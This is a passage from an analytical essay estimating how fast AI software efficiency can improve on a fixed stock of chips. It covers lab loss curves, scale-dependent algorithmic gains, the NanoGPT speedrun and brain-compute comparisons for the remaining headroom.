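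The two explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. If OpenAI has been drawing on a backlog, the loss should go back to falling at roughly its earlier pace once the backlog is used up. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, a fall of 0.04 a year would bring OpenAI to 0.70 around September 2027. At METR's faster rate, it would get there by February of that year. A loss of 0.70 in February would be evidence against the view that the backlog had already run out, but it would not prove that research had become more productive, since OpenAI could also get there by training on more chips.

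### The missing training compute

OpenAI did not publish its models' training compute, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall in loss came from software and how much from larger training runs. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which is the most important missing evidence.

To calculate the software multiplier from two models' losses, an outsider would also have to know the irreducible loss E, the exponent a and the growth in training compute. The multiplier formula uses the losses, E and a to give the total growth in effective compute between the models. Dividing this total by the growth in training compute gives the software multiplier. In the example here, GPT-4o is the old model, with a loss of 0.904, and GPT-6.2 is the new one, with a loss of 0.761. The example uses the Chinchilla value of about 0.15 for a and assumes,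 purely for illustration, that GPT-6.2 used ten times as much training compute as GPT-4o.

| Assumed irreducible loss (E) | Total growth in effective compute | Software multiplier if training compute grew tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 71 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 3,300 | 330 |

The same two losses could mean that software got slightly worse or that it became hundreds of times more efficient. The only firm bound on E is that it is below 0.732, because OpenAI's unreleased model has already reached that loss. If GPT-6.2 used a hundred times as much training compute as GPT-4o instead of ten, every number in the last column would be a tenth as large.

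The totals in the table also depend on the exponent a, and the Chinchilla value for it comes from a different kind of text and older training methods. If a were 0.30 for OpenAI's code, each total would shrink to its square root, so 19 would become about 4.4.

OpenAI could resolve most of this by training a series of small models with GPT-4o's method and measuring their loss on the same code. It could then estimate E and a by fitting a scaling law to the results, much as Magic did for its own method. OpenAI would then need to disclose the training compute of only the two models being compared.

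Even then, if OpenAI kept GPT-4o small and trained it on extra text to make it cheap to run, but did not do the same with GPT-6.2, part of the apparent software gain would come from no longer keeping the model small. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can get this gain only once, and every answer then costs more to produce.

### Anthropic's curve

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan published the equivalent curve for Anthropic. According to 凤凰网, Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 a year later. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had 0.279. In 2026, the loss fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model. Anthropic also plotted three unreleased models, with losses of 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November.

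Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but the gap could come from the test data rather than from better prediction. Each company tested its models on its own code, and some code is much more repetitive than other code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan therefore considers only the slopes comparable.

The slopes are also hard to compare, because a fall of 0.02 is a bigger relative change from 0.25 than from 0.90. Percentages avoid this problem. Anthropic's loss fell by 24% between Claude 1 and Fable 5.2, while OpenAI's fell by 16% between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2, over roughly the same period. But GPT-4 was a much stronger model than Claude 1, so Anthropic had more easy gains left to make. Converting either percentage into effective compute would also require knowing the irreducible loss of each codebase.

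Anthropic's data can help test whether the 2026 break is specific to OpenAI. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. The difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was relatively flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept declining.

The listed values also suggest a weak break in the trend. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell by about 0.031 a year if Fable 5.2 launched in September, as 凤凰网 reports, or about 0.022 if it is dated to Anthropic's own announcement in November. The rate doubles, to about 0.043, only if the unreleased November model is used as the endpoint instead of Fable 5.2. That comparison is not quite fair, because the earlier values come from released models, and Anthropic may have had better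 unreleased ones then too.

This favours the view that OpenAI's sevenfold change comes largely from the company's own history. If AI assistance had suddenly made pretraining research several times more productive across the industry, there would probably be a clearer break in the trend at Anthropic, whose staff also rely heavily on AI. However, an acceleration that began in the autumn would barely show yet in released models, and the unreleased models are consistent with one.

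Anthropic's record is also more informative about compute, because the company has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan argues that algorithms have improved so quickly in recent years that these improvements account for most of the growth in capability. As AI research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP.

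That would be encouraging for a developer with a fixed stock of chips. But Kaplan adds that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Even if the size of a single training run is limited, a company can keep buying chips for these uses. Anthropic has not shown that it could have found the same methods on the chips it owned three years ago.

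### Capability gains that loss misses

On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Their losses were almost the same, at 0.904 and 0.902. OpenAI's o1 came between them, with the same loss as GPT-4o and a score of 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, at 0.876, but scored only 137.

The gap has not closed since. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's unreleased August model scored 175.8 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, though Fable 5.2's loss was only 0.001 lower. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower.

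Ivanov tried to measure how fast capability rises when loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of each one's base model, adjusting for differences between tokenizers. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. The coefficient on the date is the yearly gain at constant loss.

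Among models with equally good base models, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so the first rate is 52% of the second (95% interval 35% to 75%). The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Restricting the data to a single company's models changed the estimate, but 52% lay inside the error bars of every variation Ivanov tried.

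Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. It would be even less certain to apply to a developer that could no longer improve its base model, because all of its researchers would then turn to post-training. They might make faster progress there, or run out of good ideas sooner.

The 52% also can't be used to estimate what software alone achieves, because over those 18 months developers could spend more compute on RL and reasoning models could use more compute on each answer. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would have to take that compute from something else, and would lose some of the 6.9 points a year. Ivanov's data do not show how many.

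Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend in February 2026, though capability growth might be expected to speed up if loss began to fall several times faster that month. On December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR published a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as the written reasoning that precedes an answer. A model that gets better at this can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model has hardly changed, and both indices let models use as many tokens as are useful.

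On this account, OpenAI's capability gains before 2026 came largely from better use of long reasoning, which does not appear in the loss, and later gains came more from pretraining, which lowers the loss. Total capability could rise steadily throughout.

The timing of earlier changes is consistent with this. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, even though OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster by a similar factor only in late 2025. Many people attribute that later change to AI assistance with research, but nostalgebraist suspects the cause is that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL for reasoning a year after OpenAI did.

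METR's explanation requires a coincidence. For the total to stay on trend, gains from longer reasoning must have slowed at about the time gains from pretraining sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from one to the other, but METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports. One could test it by rescoring all of OpenAI's models with the same limit on output tokens. If the explanation is right, their scores under that limit should also show a break in early 2026.

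## Improvements that pay off only in larger training runs

Some methods help more in large training runs than in small ones. Because of these scale-dependent improvements, nobody could fully separate the gains from better software from the gains from more compute, even if OpenAI and Anthropic published the size of every training run. A developer that can no longer enlarge its runs also gets less from these improvements than past progress suggests.

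### A shift or a change of slope

On a graph with logarithmic axes, reducible loss falls in a straight line as training compute increases. A scale-independent improvement moves the whole line to the left, so the efficiency multiplier is the same at every level of compute. A scale-dependent improvement makes the line steeper, so the gap between the old and new lines widens and the multiplier grows as compute increases.

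Suppose the old method's reducible loss is A × C^(−a) and the new method's is B × C^(−b), where C is training compute. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the old method's compute gives the multiplier for a new-method run of size C:

m(C) = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

When b equals a, the last factor is 1 and the multiplier is constant. When b is larger, the multiplier keeps growing with C.

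If an old method has a scaling exponent of 0.15, a new one has an exponent of 0.18, and the two perform equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, the new method's compute multiplier is (C/10²⁰)^0.2, where C is the training compute in FLOP. The multiplier is 10 at 10²⁵ FLOP and about 20 in the hundred-day run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10¹⁹ FLOP it is only 0.63, so a researcher who tested the new method at that scale would find that it needs 1.6 times as much compute as the old one, and would probably drop it.

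If training runs grow 4.2-fold a year, the historical rate that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses for leading models, the multiplier rises by a factor of 4.2^0.2, or 1.33, each year. Software then appears to improve by 33% a year, even if nobody has had a new idea since the method was invented. If the supply of chips stops growing, the developer keeps its twentyfold gain but no longer gets the 33% yearly improvement.

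### Retraining a decade of methods

A team at MIT led by Hans Gundlach trained models with and without certain inventions to try to find out which ones produced the 22,000-fold gain in Ho and colleagues' 2024 trend.

The first experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* were ablations on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The team replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest saving, 1.87-fold, came from applying normalisation before each layer's main computation instead of after it. Normalisation keeps the network's internal numbers in a workable range. AdamW, the usual optimiser, reduced the compute needed 1.67-fold compared with a simpler optimiser. A newer way of encoding each token's position reduced it 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function 1.17-fold.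 Changes to the learning-rate schedule saved less than 5%.

Multiplying these savings together overstates their combined effect. When the team reverted four components at once, the separate results implied a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the fitted curves showed a loss of only 1.33-fold, and individual training curves showed 2.7-fold. The old components apparently work better with one another than any of them does alone in a modern model. Estimates that multiply published gains, as forecasters often do, will therefore be too high.

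These changes could not account for anything close to a 22,000-fold gain, so the team examined the effect of scale. It compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time and were the leading design for language before 2017. It trained both at eight widths and put equal effort into tuning each. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 11.2 million. At the team's ratio of 40 tokens per parameter, training the largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which the example stock of 100,000 chips could perform in five thousandths of a second.

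The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew even within this narrow range. To reach a loss of 5.3, which takes a transformer about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To reach a loss of 4.4, which takes a transformer about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. (The paper's first version, from November 2025, gave 6.3 and 26.) But transformers with and without the newer components had almost the same slope.

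The other scale-dependent change is the Chinchilla correction, which replaced an influential 2020 rule that led developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models and too little into more training text. The two rules nearly agree at the sizes where researchers first fitted them, but following the older one becomes less efficient in very large runs. The MIT team calculated this effect from published scaling laws rather than by training models.

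Extending these results to the largest models of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives the following multipliers over an LSTM:

| Change | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Correct balance of parameters and text | 3.7 |
| All other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total averages 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The first version of the paper put it at 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. That version also gave a total of more than 20,000-fold by 2025, when the largest runs it considered had reached 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The revised total is about a seventh of the 22,000-fold trend. Better data, better tokenizers and many small inventions that the team did not test could make up the difference.

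At a fixed scale the gains are much smaller. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach interpolates the first version's results at 10¹⁸ FLOP and gets a 155-fold gain over the same 11 years, or 1.58-fold a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that nearly all of this gain still comes from the switch to transformers. For 2019 to 2023, when the transformer was already in use, the gain predicted from the experiments is only 2.85-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year. Of all these rates, this is the closest to what a developer with fixed chips would have seen, although it covers few inventions and very small models.

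### How far the evidence stretches

The largest runs of 2023 used nearly five orders of magnitude more compute than the largest run in these experiments, so extrapolating to them greatly magnifies any error in the measured slopes. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860, respectively. The yearly rate would vary less, from 1.75-fold to 2.6-fold. Researchers are unlikely to test the extrapolation directly, because that would require training an LSTM with 10²² FLOP or more.

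The comparison may also have understated what LSTMs can do, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. In one of the MIT team's tests, turning off dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, cut a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Other settings might narrow the gap further, particularly at larger sizes. However, an earlier study of speech models also found a steeper slope for transformers, and the extrapolated 77-fold advantage for 2017 is not far above earlier estimates of 60-fold and of 20- to 50-fold. The growing advantage is therefore fairly well supported up to about 10¹⁹ FLOP, but much less so beyond that.

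The estimate of "all other changes" is probably too low because it treats mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both found that the gain grows with scale. A commenter in the forum thread *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* explains that some comparisons understate the gain because they give mixture-of-experts and dense models the same number of training tokens per active parameter. A model that uses one in 32 of its experts can have a sixfold advantage over a dense model, but only if it trains on about six times as many tokens per active parameter. Counting these larger gains would raise the estimate of past progress, but it would also make more of that progress depend on scale.

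The experiments leave out data and post-training, whose benefits may also depend on scale, though not always in the same direction. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering text helps small runs but hurts once compute is large enough. RL probably helps larger runs more, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes. Forethought thinks RL's benefits probably grow strongly with scale but knows of no experiment that shows this. A developer whose models are already strong enough for RL would still benefit from better RL methods after it stopped adding chips.

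### Would a fixed stock choke software progress?

The pessimistic argument about fixed chips has four premises:

1. Most past software progress came from methods whose multipliers grow with the size of the training run.
2. Those multipliers grew because developers kept enlarging their runs.
3. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can't keep enlarging its runs.
4. New methods that help at the developer's present scale will arrive no faster than before.

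If all four are true, software progress slows sharply when the supply of chips stops growing.

The MIT experiments support the first two for pretraining up to 2023, but only when the LSTM is the point of comparison. By the figures in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, if a developer trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the method, their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year. Their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer does not rise, because the experiments treat the mixture-of-experts gain as constant. A forecaster would therefore be wrong to treat the 63% as a rate of invention, and can avoid this mistake by comparing each year's method with the previous year's.

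The third premise is nearly true. The developer could train for longer or move chips from inference to training, but each change would give it a one-time gain of perhaps a few times more training compute.

The fourth premise is the doubtful one. A larger training run can make new methods worth using as well as raise the value of old ones, and some of those methods may still be undiscovered when a developer stops adding chips. Forethought therefore argues that scale dependence could make software progress on fixed chips either slower or faster than past trends suggest. A developer stuck at 10²⁷ FLOP might have useful methods available that nobody could have noticed at 10²². In the forum thread, one reader thought the result made a software-only explosion unlikely, while another replied that if two changes produced 91% of the progress (the first version's figure for 2025), nobody can say what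 a third would do. Two changes in 11 years are too few to estimate how often such discoveries occur, which is a reason for wider error bars but hardly a reason to expect another transformer soon.

### Davidson's correction

Scale dependence biases forecasts only if the rates forecasters use include gains from larger runs. In a post of November 26, 2026, Davidson accepts that the rates include such gains but argues that the bias is probably small, because companies are likely to re-measure their progress every few months. A method then has little time to benefit from larger runs before it becomes part of the baseline.

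Davidson's example uses invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP, and its best of 2026 with newer methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It calculates from the scaling curve of the 2025 methods that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The measured gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3, which Davidson rounds to 3.

To remove the effect of scale, the company asks how well a model trained with the 2026 methods would do with only 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, so the gain at constant scale is a factor of 2.5. The remaining factor of 1.3 came from the larger run, and a developer with a fixed set of chips would not have gained it.

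The MIT measurements suggest that a bias of this size is realistic. A thirtyfold increase in compute, from 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, raised the transformer's advantage from 7.9 to 29. At that rate, tripling the compute raises the advantage by a factor of about 1.5. So even in a year with an invention as important as the transformer, a company that re-measured after one tripling would overstate the gain by only about 50%.

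But small yearly differences compound, and over three years the uncorrected rate would overstate the total gain by a factor of 2.4. On a logarithmic scale, the corrected growth rate is about a quarter lower, which could matter if returns to research are close to the level needed for software progress to sustain itself.

Davidson is also guessing about how companies measure progress. The reply does not help a forecast based on a decade-long public trend, such as Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.7-fold a year, because training runs grew by many orders of magnitude during that decade. Davidson wants companies to publish the figures needed for the correction. This should take little extra computing, because the example stock of chips could complete the 10²⁵-FLOP run in three days, and a company that fits scaling laws has usually trained several smaller models anyway.

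### A public race on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, shows how software can speed up training on fixed hardware. Contestants race to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips, under rules published in the competition's code repository (Jordan, *modded-nanogpt*). Models in the main contest use about 124 million parameters for each token, as many as the smallest version of GPT-2.

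The NanoGPT speedrun's May 2024 baseline took 45 minutes. By January 2025 contestants had cut the time to about 3 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that it then hardly changed until July, before falling to 2 minutes 20 seconds. METR (2026) counted 77 records by March 2026, when the time was 86 seconds. Three Yale students reached 81.2 seconds in May. On October 28, Brunborg (2026) reported a cut from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 in *N-gram hinted language modeling*. Overall, the time fell about 400-fold in 29 months, from 2,700 seconds to 6.7.

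Progress in the contest slowed and then picked up again, so the results don't support a smooth decline in returns. The first fifteenfold gain came mostly from catching up with existing techniques. METR found that only one of the first 20 records used a newly invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones. The new idea in that early record was Muon, an optimiser that developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, later adopted. Another large early gain, a 30% speed-up, came from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool for the transformer's attention step. From early 2025, most records saved less than 5% each.

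Brunborg's sixfold gain is by far the largest single step. It comes from "retrieval-augmented n-gram hints", where an n-gram is a short run of consecutive tokens. As the name suggests, the model looks up such runs, so it does not have to learn everything through its parameters.

Gundlach estimates that running the chips harder contributed only about 1.1-fold to the earlier gains and that the rest came from using fewer FLOP. Counting from the original GPT-2 in 2019, Gundlach finds that efficiency on this task rose 1.61-fold a year, close to the 1.58-fold interpolated from the MIT experiments. That calculation predates the latest records. If the thirteenfold reduction in time since March 2026 also came from fewer FLOP, the yearly rate since 2019 would be about 2.3-fold. One contestant's idea accounts for most of that change, so the average rate is a poor guide to the next year.

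The contest fixes the chips and the target loss, but not the training compute. At the speed and utilisation assumed for the example stock, eight chips perform about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 45 minutes and only 2 × 10¹⁶ in 6.7 seconds. Contestants are therefore looking for methods that work in ever smaller runs. A developer with a fixed stock would instead keep its runs at full size and try to get a lower loss from them. A method with a steeper slope could be very valuable to that developer and still lose the speedrun. N-gram hints may help less in large runs than in the speedrun, since a very large model has already memorised many common phrases.

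Some evidence suggests that the results carry over to somewhat larger models. Gundlach found similar but slightly smaller gains when contestants' methods were applied to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But some tricks work only at one model size, and Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, expects that some of the innovations won't scale. METR says that training a mixture-of-experts model with more than 100 billion parameters probably raises quite different problems. The contest also fixes the training data, so it excludes improvements to the data, which may be a major source of progress.

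Contestants can also test every idea at full scale within minutes, which a leading developer cannot do. The Yale students' *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes dozens of failed experiments before a change that saved 0.6 seconds. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 AI models made 153 autonomous attempts at a version of the contest limited to optimisers, and the best closed 82% of the gap to the human record after nearly nine days of work. A developer whose full-scale run takes a hundred days has to judge ideas from smaller runs, where a scale-dependent improvement may look useless.

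## The human brain as a yardstick for remaining headroom

The speedrun shows only how much contestants have already saved. The remaining headroom is the factor by which software could still raise effective compute on the same chips before reaching a limit. One way to estimate it is to look for something that learns with much less compute than a language model, and the obvious candidate is the human brain.

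The best-known estimate of this kind is Forethought's figure of about twelve orders of magnitude, from early 2025. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. Training GPT-6, then still a future model, would take about 10²⁹ FLOP.
3. If a GPT-6 operation is as useful as a brain operation, human learning is about five orders of magnitude more efficient than GPT-6's training.
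4. Better data than people get, and better algorithms than the brain's, would add another 4 to 10 orders.
5. Software therefore has 9 to 15 orders of headroom, with a midpoint of 12.

In a version of the note dated 14 February 2025, the fourth premise gives a range of 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, which makes the total about 13. Forethought called the note rough and was less confident than usual in its methods.

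### Where the numbers come from

The computation in a human lifetime is estimated by multiplying the brain's speed, in FLOP/s, by the number of seconds lived. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating that speed. He gave most weight to a method that estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what it can do. For example, if 10¹⁴ synapses (the connections between neurons) each pass on one signal a second, and modelling a signal takes 10 FLOP, then modelling the whole brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

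Carlsmith found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible for matching the human brain's performance on tasks. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a thirty-year lifetime, or about 10⁹ seconds, takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. The example stock of chips could perform that many in seven hours.

Forethought extrapolated the GPT-6 figure by assuming that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by the same factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), a New York Times article in Italian translation, gives 5 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. That is a 4,200-fold increase, and a second increase of the same size gives about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP for GPT-6.

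The extra 4 to 10 orders of magnitude come from Davidson and Houlden's list of ways to improve on human learning, in Forethought's later paper on the size of a software intelligence explosion.

| Possible improvement | Reasoning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|---|
| More data | The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but sees only about 10⁹ data points, at one a second | 10 to 100,000 |
| More relevant data | Experts spend at most eight hours a day learning their own subject | 3 to 10 |
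| Better data | Good teachers and superhuman demonstrations could replace ordinary experience | 3 to 300 |
| Fewer physical constraints | Neurons signal slowly, can't share weights and learn only from their neighbours | 3 to 100 |
| The best of human variation | People differ greatly in ability, so combining the best mutations should help | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | Evolution searches blindly and often settles for poor designs | 3 to 30 |
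| Better coordination | Copies of a model could share internal states instead of talking | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives a factor of about 7,300, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives 9 × 10¹³, or roughly 14 orders. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper estimate to 10 orders because 14 seemed extreme and they suspected that they had counted some gains twice.

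### Does evolution count as training?

Unlike a language model, which starts training with random parameters, a baby starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. If evolution's work counted as training, human learning would be far less efficient than any language model's training, and the third premise would fail. A million people living for a million years, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, would perform 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and animals had nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years before that.

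But the genome is too small to pass on much knowledge. Forethought puts its capacity at about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes), which is too little to specify each of 10¹⁴ synapses. In the comment under backslashN's post, Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each token. At 8 bits each, those parameters would hold 3,600 times as much as the genome. Evolution must have handed down mainly a design, a way of learning and some instincts, and people acquire nearly everything else during their lives.

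Evolution's closest equivalent in AI is the research that goes into a developer's training code. Training compute excludes that research, so it is consistent to exclude evolution from the 10²⁴. The brain is evidence that a very efficient learner can exist, but developers would still have to find a design for one, and evolution needed an enormous search to produce the brain. Researchers can search much more intelligently than random mutation does, but the brain's FLOP count doesn't indicate how much experiment compute they would need.

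### Is a brain operation worth a chip operation?

Carlsmith's figures are amounts of computing power that would probably be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. They are not estimates of the minimum, because the method that needs the least compute may be nothing like the brain's. They also don't provide a way to convert neurons into chips. If the true requirement is well below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a lifetime of learning takes less compute than the first premise assumes, and the gap is wider. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low estimates.

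A count of FLOP also ignores memory. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would need 100 terabytes, the memory of several hundred current AI chips, while two or three chips could supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the example stock's speed and utilisation. Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate. If the brain learns efficiently because it has a vast number of connections and uses each one rarely, chips would imitate it badly, and waiting for data would use up much of the time they saved.

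The third premise also requires the trained model to do as much with each operation as a person does. Forethought's later paper justifies this by its definition of the AI it studies, which can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. A company with 1,000 researchers would then need the equivalent of 900,000 people. With 10²¹ FLOP/s, and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for each human-equivalent, it could run a million. The equality therefore comes from the paper's choice of which AI to study, and nobody has measured it. Davidson and Houlden guess that training this AI would take 10²⁸ FLOP and be 2 to 6 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.

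### Paying for breadth

Comparing a leading model's training with a single human education is hardly fair, because the model writes in dozens of languages and covers more law, medicine and chemistry than any one person knows.

Suppose a model covers the work of 100 specialists, who share 18 years of general learning and then each spend 12 years on their own subject. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the general learning takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, counted once, and the specialist learning takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP per person, for a total of about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP used a thousand times as much compute as one person, but only 25 times as much as this group. Breadth would then explain more than half of the gap between the model and one person on a logarithmic scale.

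A developer that only wants its models to do AI research might recover some of this by training on less law and chemistry. But the models would be narrower, and they might reason less well, since nobody knows how much a model's skill in one subject depends on what it learned from others. The "more relevant data" item in the table raises the same issue, because it assumes training data even narrower than a human education. A developer that wants its next model to be as broad as its last can't count either saving as headroom.

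### Should the extra gains be multiplied?

More data is the largest item in the table and one of the weakest. It relies on the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, by which a network with 10¹⁴ parameters should see 2 × 10¹⁵ data points instead of 10⁹. Taken literally, the Chinchilla fit implies that such a network, trained on 10⁹ data points, would predict no better than a model with 250 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens. Training that smaller model would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, compared with the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ that Bhatia gives for GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model, from 2018.

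People learn more in thirty years than GPT-1 did. Either a second of human experience teaches much more than one token, or the brain follows a different scaling law. Either explanation would make the gain from more data smaller than 100,000-fold, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. Forethought acknowledges that the brain may have a quite different optimum, but finds it very plausible that people die before they have learned as much as their brains could hold.

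Several of the other items overlap. Well-chosen data reduces the need for more data, and sharing weights is itself a better learning algorithm. Some of the variation between people presumably comes from differences in how well their brains learn. Coordination concerns how copies work together after training, so it isn't a gain in training efficiency.

If the overlap within data and within algorithms were complete, only the largest item of each kind would count. The product, excluding coordination, would be 30 to 10 million, or 1.5 to 7 orders of magnitude. If the seven items were instead fully independent, they would be unlikely to all be low or all be high. Their product would be about 9 orders, with a 90% interval of roughly 7 to 11, assuming every value in each range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 4 to 10 orders lies between these two cases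 and is a reasonable compromise, but the ranges it starts from are mostly guesses.

### The sum with 2026 figures

GPT-6 now exists, and it took far less compute than the 10²⁹ FLOP Forethought projected. Bhatia reports nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, about a hundredth of that projection. One outside guess for Claude Mythos is also about 10²⁷ FLOP. Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guesses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a larger Anthropic model whose pretraining is due to begin in January 2027.

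The table below keeps the extra 4 to 10 orders of magnitude fixed and changes only the training compute and the brain's speed. Each cell gives the gap between the model and a human lifetime, followed by the total headroom in orders of magnitude.

| Training compute | Brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s | Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ (ceiling for most 2026 Claude models) | 4; total 8 to 14 | 2; total 6 to 12 | 0; total 4 to 10 |
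| 10²⁷ (GPT-6 Astra) | 5; total 9 to 15 | 3; total 7 to 13 | 1; total 5 to 11 |
| 10²⁹ (the 2025 projection) | 7; total 11 to 17 | 5; total 9 to 15 | 3; total 7 to 13 |

Using GPT-6 Astra's actual compute and the middle figure for the brain lowers the midpoint of the headroom estimate from 12 orders of magnitude to 10. The example developer's hundred-day run could then one day match what would take 3.5 × 10³⁶ FLOP with today's methods, instead of 3.5 × 10³⁸. If the extra gains overlap, they would add only 1.5 to 7 orders of magnitude, lowering the total for GPT-6 Astra to between 4.5 and 10.

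The two missing orders of magnitude have more than one explanation. If GPT-6 Astra is as capable as the model Forethought had in mind, better software has already used up two orders of the original headroom. If it is less capable, the two estimates start from different levels of ability, and a model that fully matched a person might still take more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The 2025 note identified GPT-6 only by its compute, so there is no way to check which explanation is right. If the second is right, the new total is too low because it leaves out the extra compute needed to match a person.

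The brain gap is also hard to add to the other gains because it measures how much less compute could produce the same ability, while the developer wants to know how much more ability the same compute could produce. Forethought presents its extra gains as answers to the developer's question, and thinks the limit on reducing compute is probably much closer. For example, no method could train a human-level model with the compute GPT-4 uses to produce a single token.

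Extrapolating the brain's thousandfold advantage above human level assumes that a brain-like learner would keep improving with a thousand lifetimes' worth of compute, and nobody has observed such a learner. Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation equates each doubling of lifetime compute with about 30 IQ points. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so it would add about 300 points, far more than IQ tests can measure.

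### Running a model at human speed

All these figures concern training. For inference, the comparison comes out very differently.

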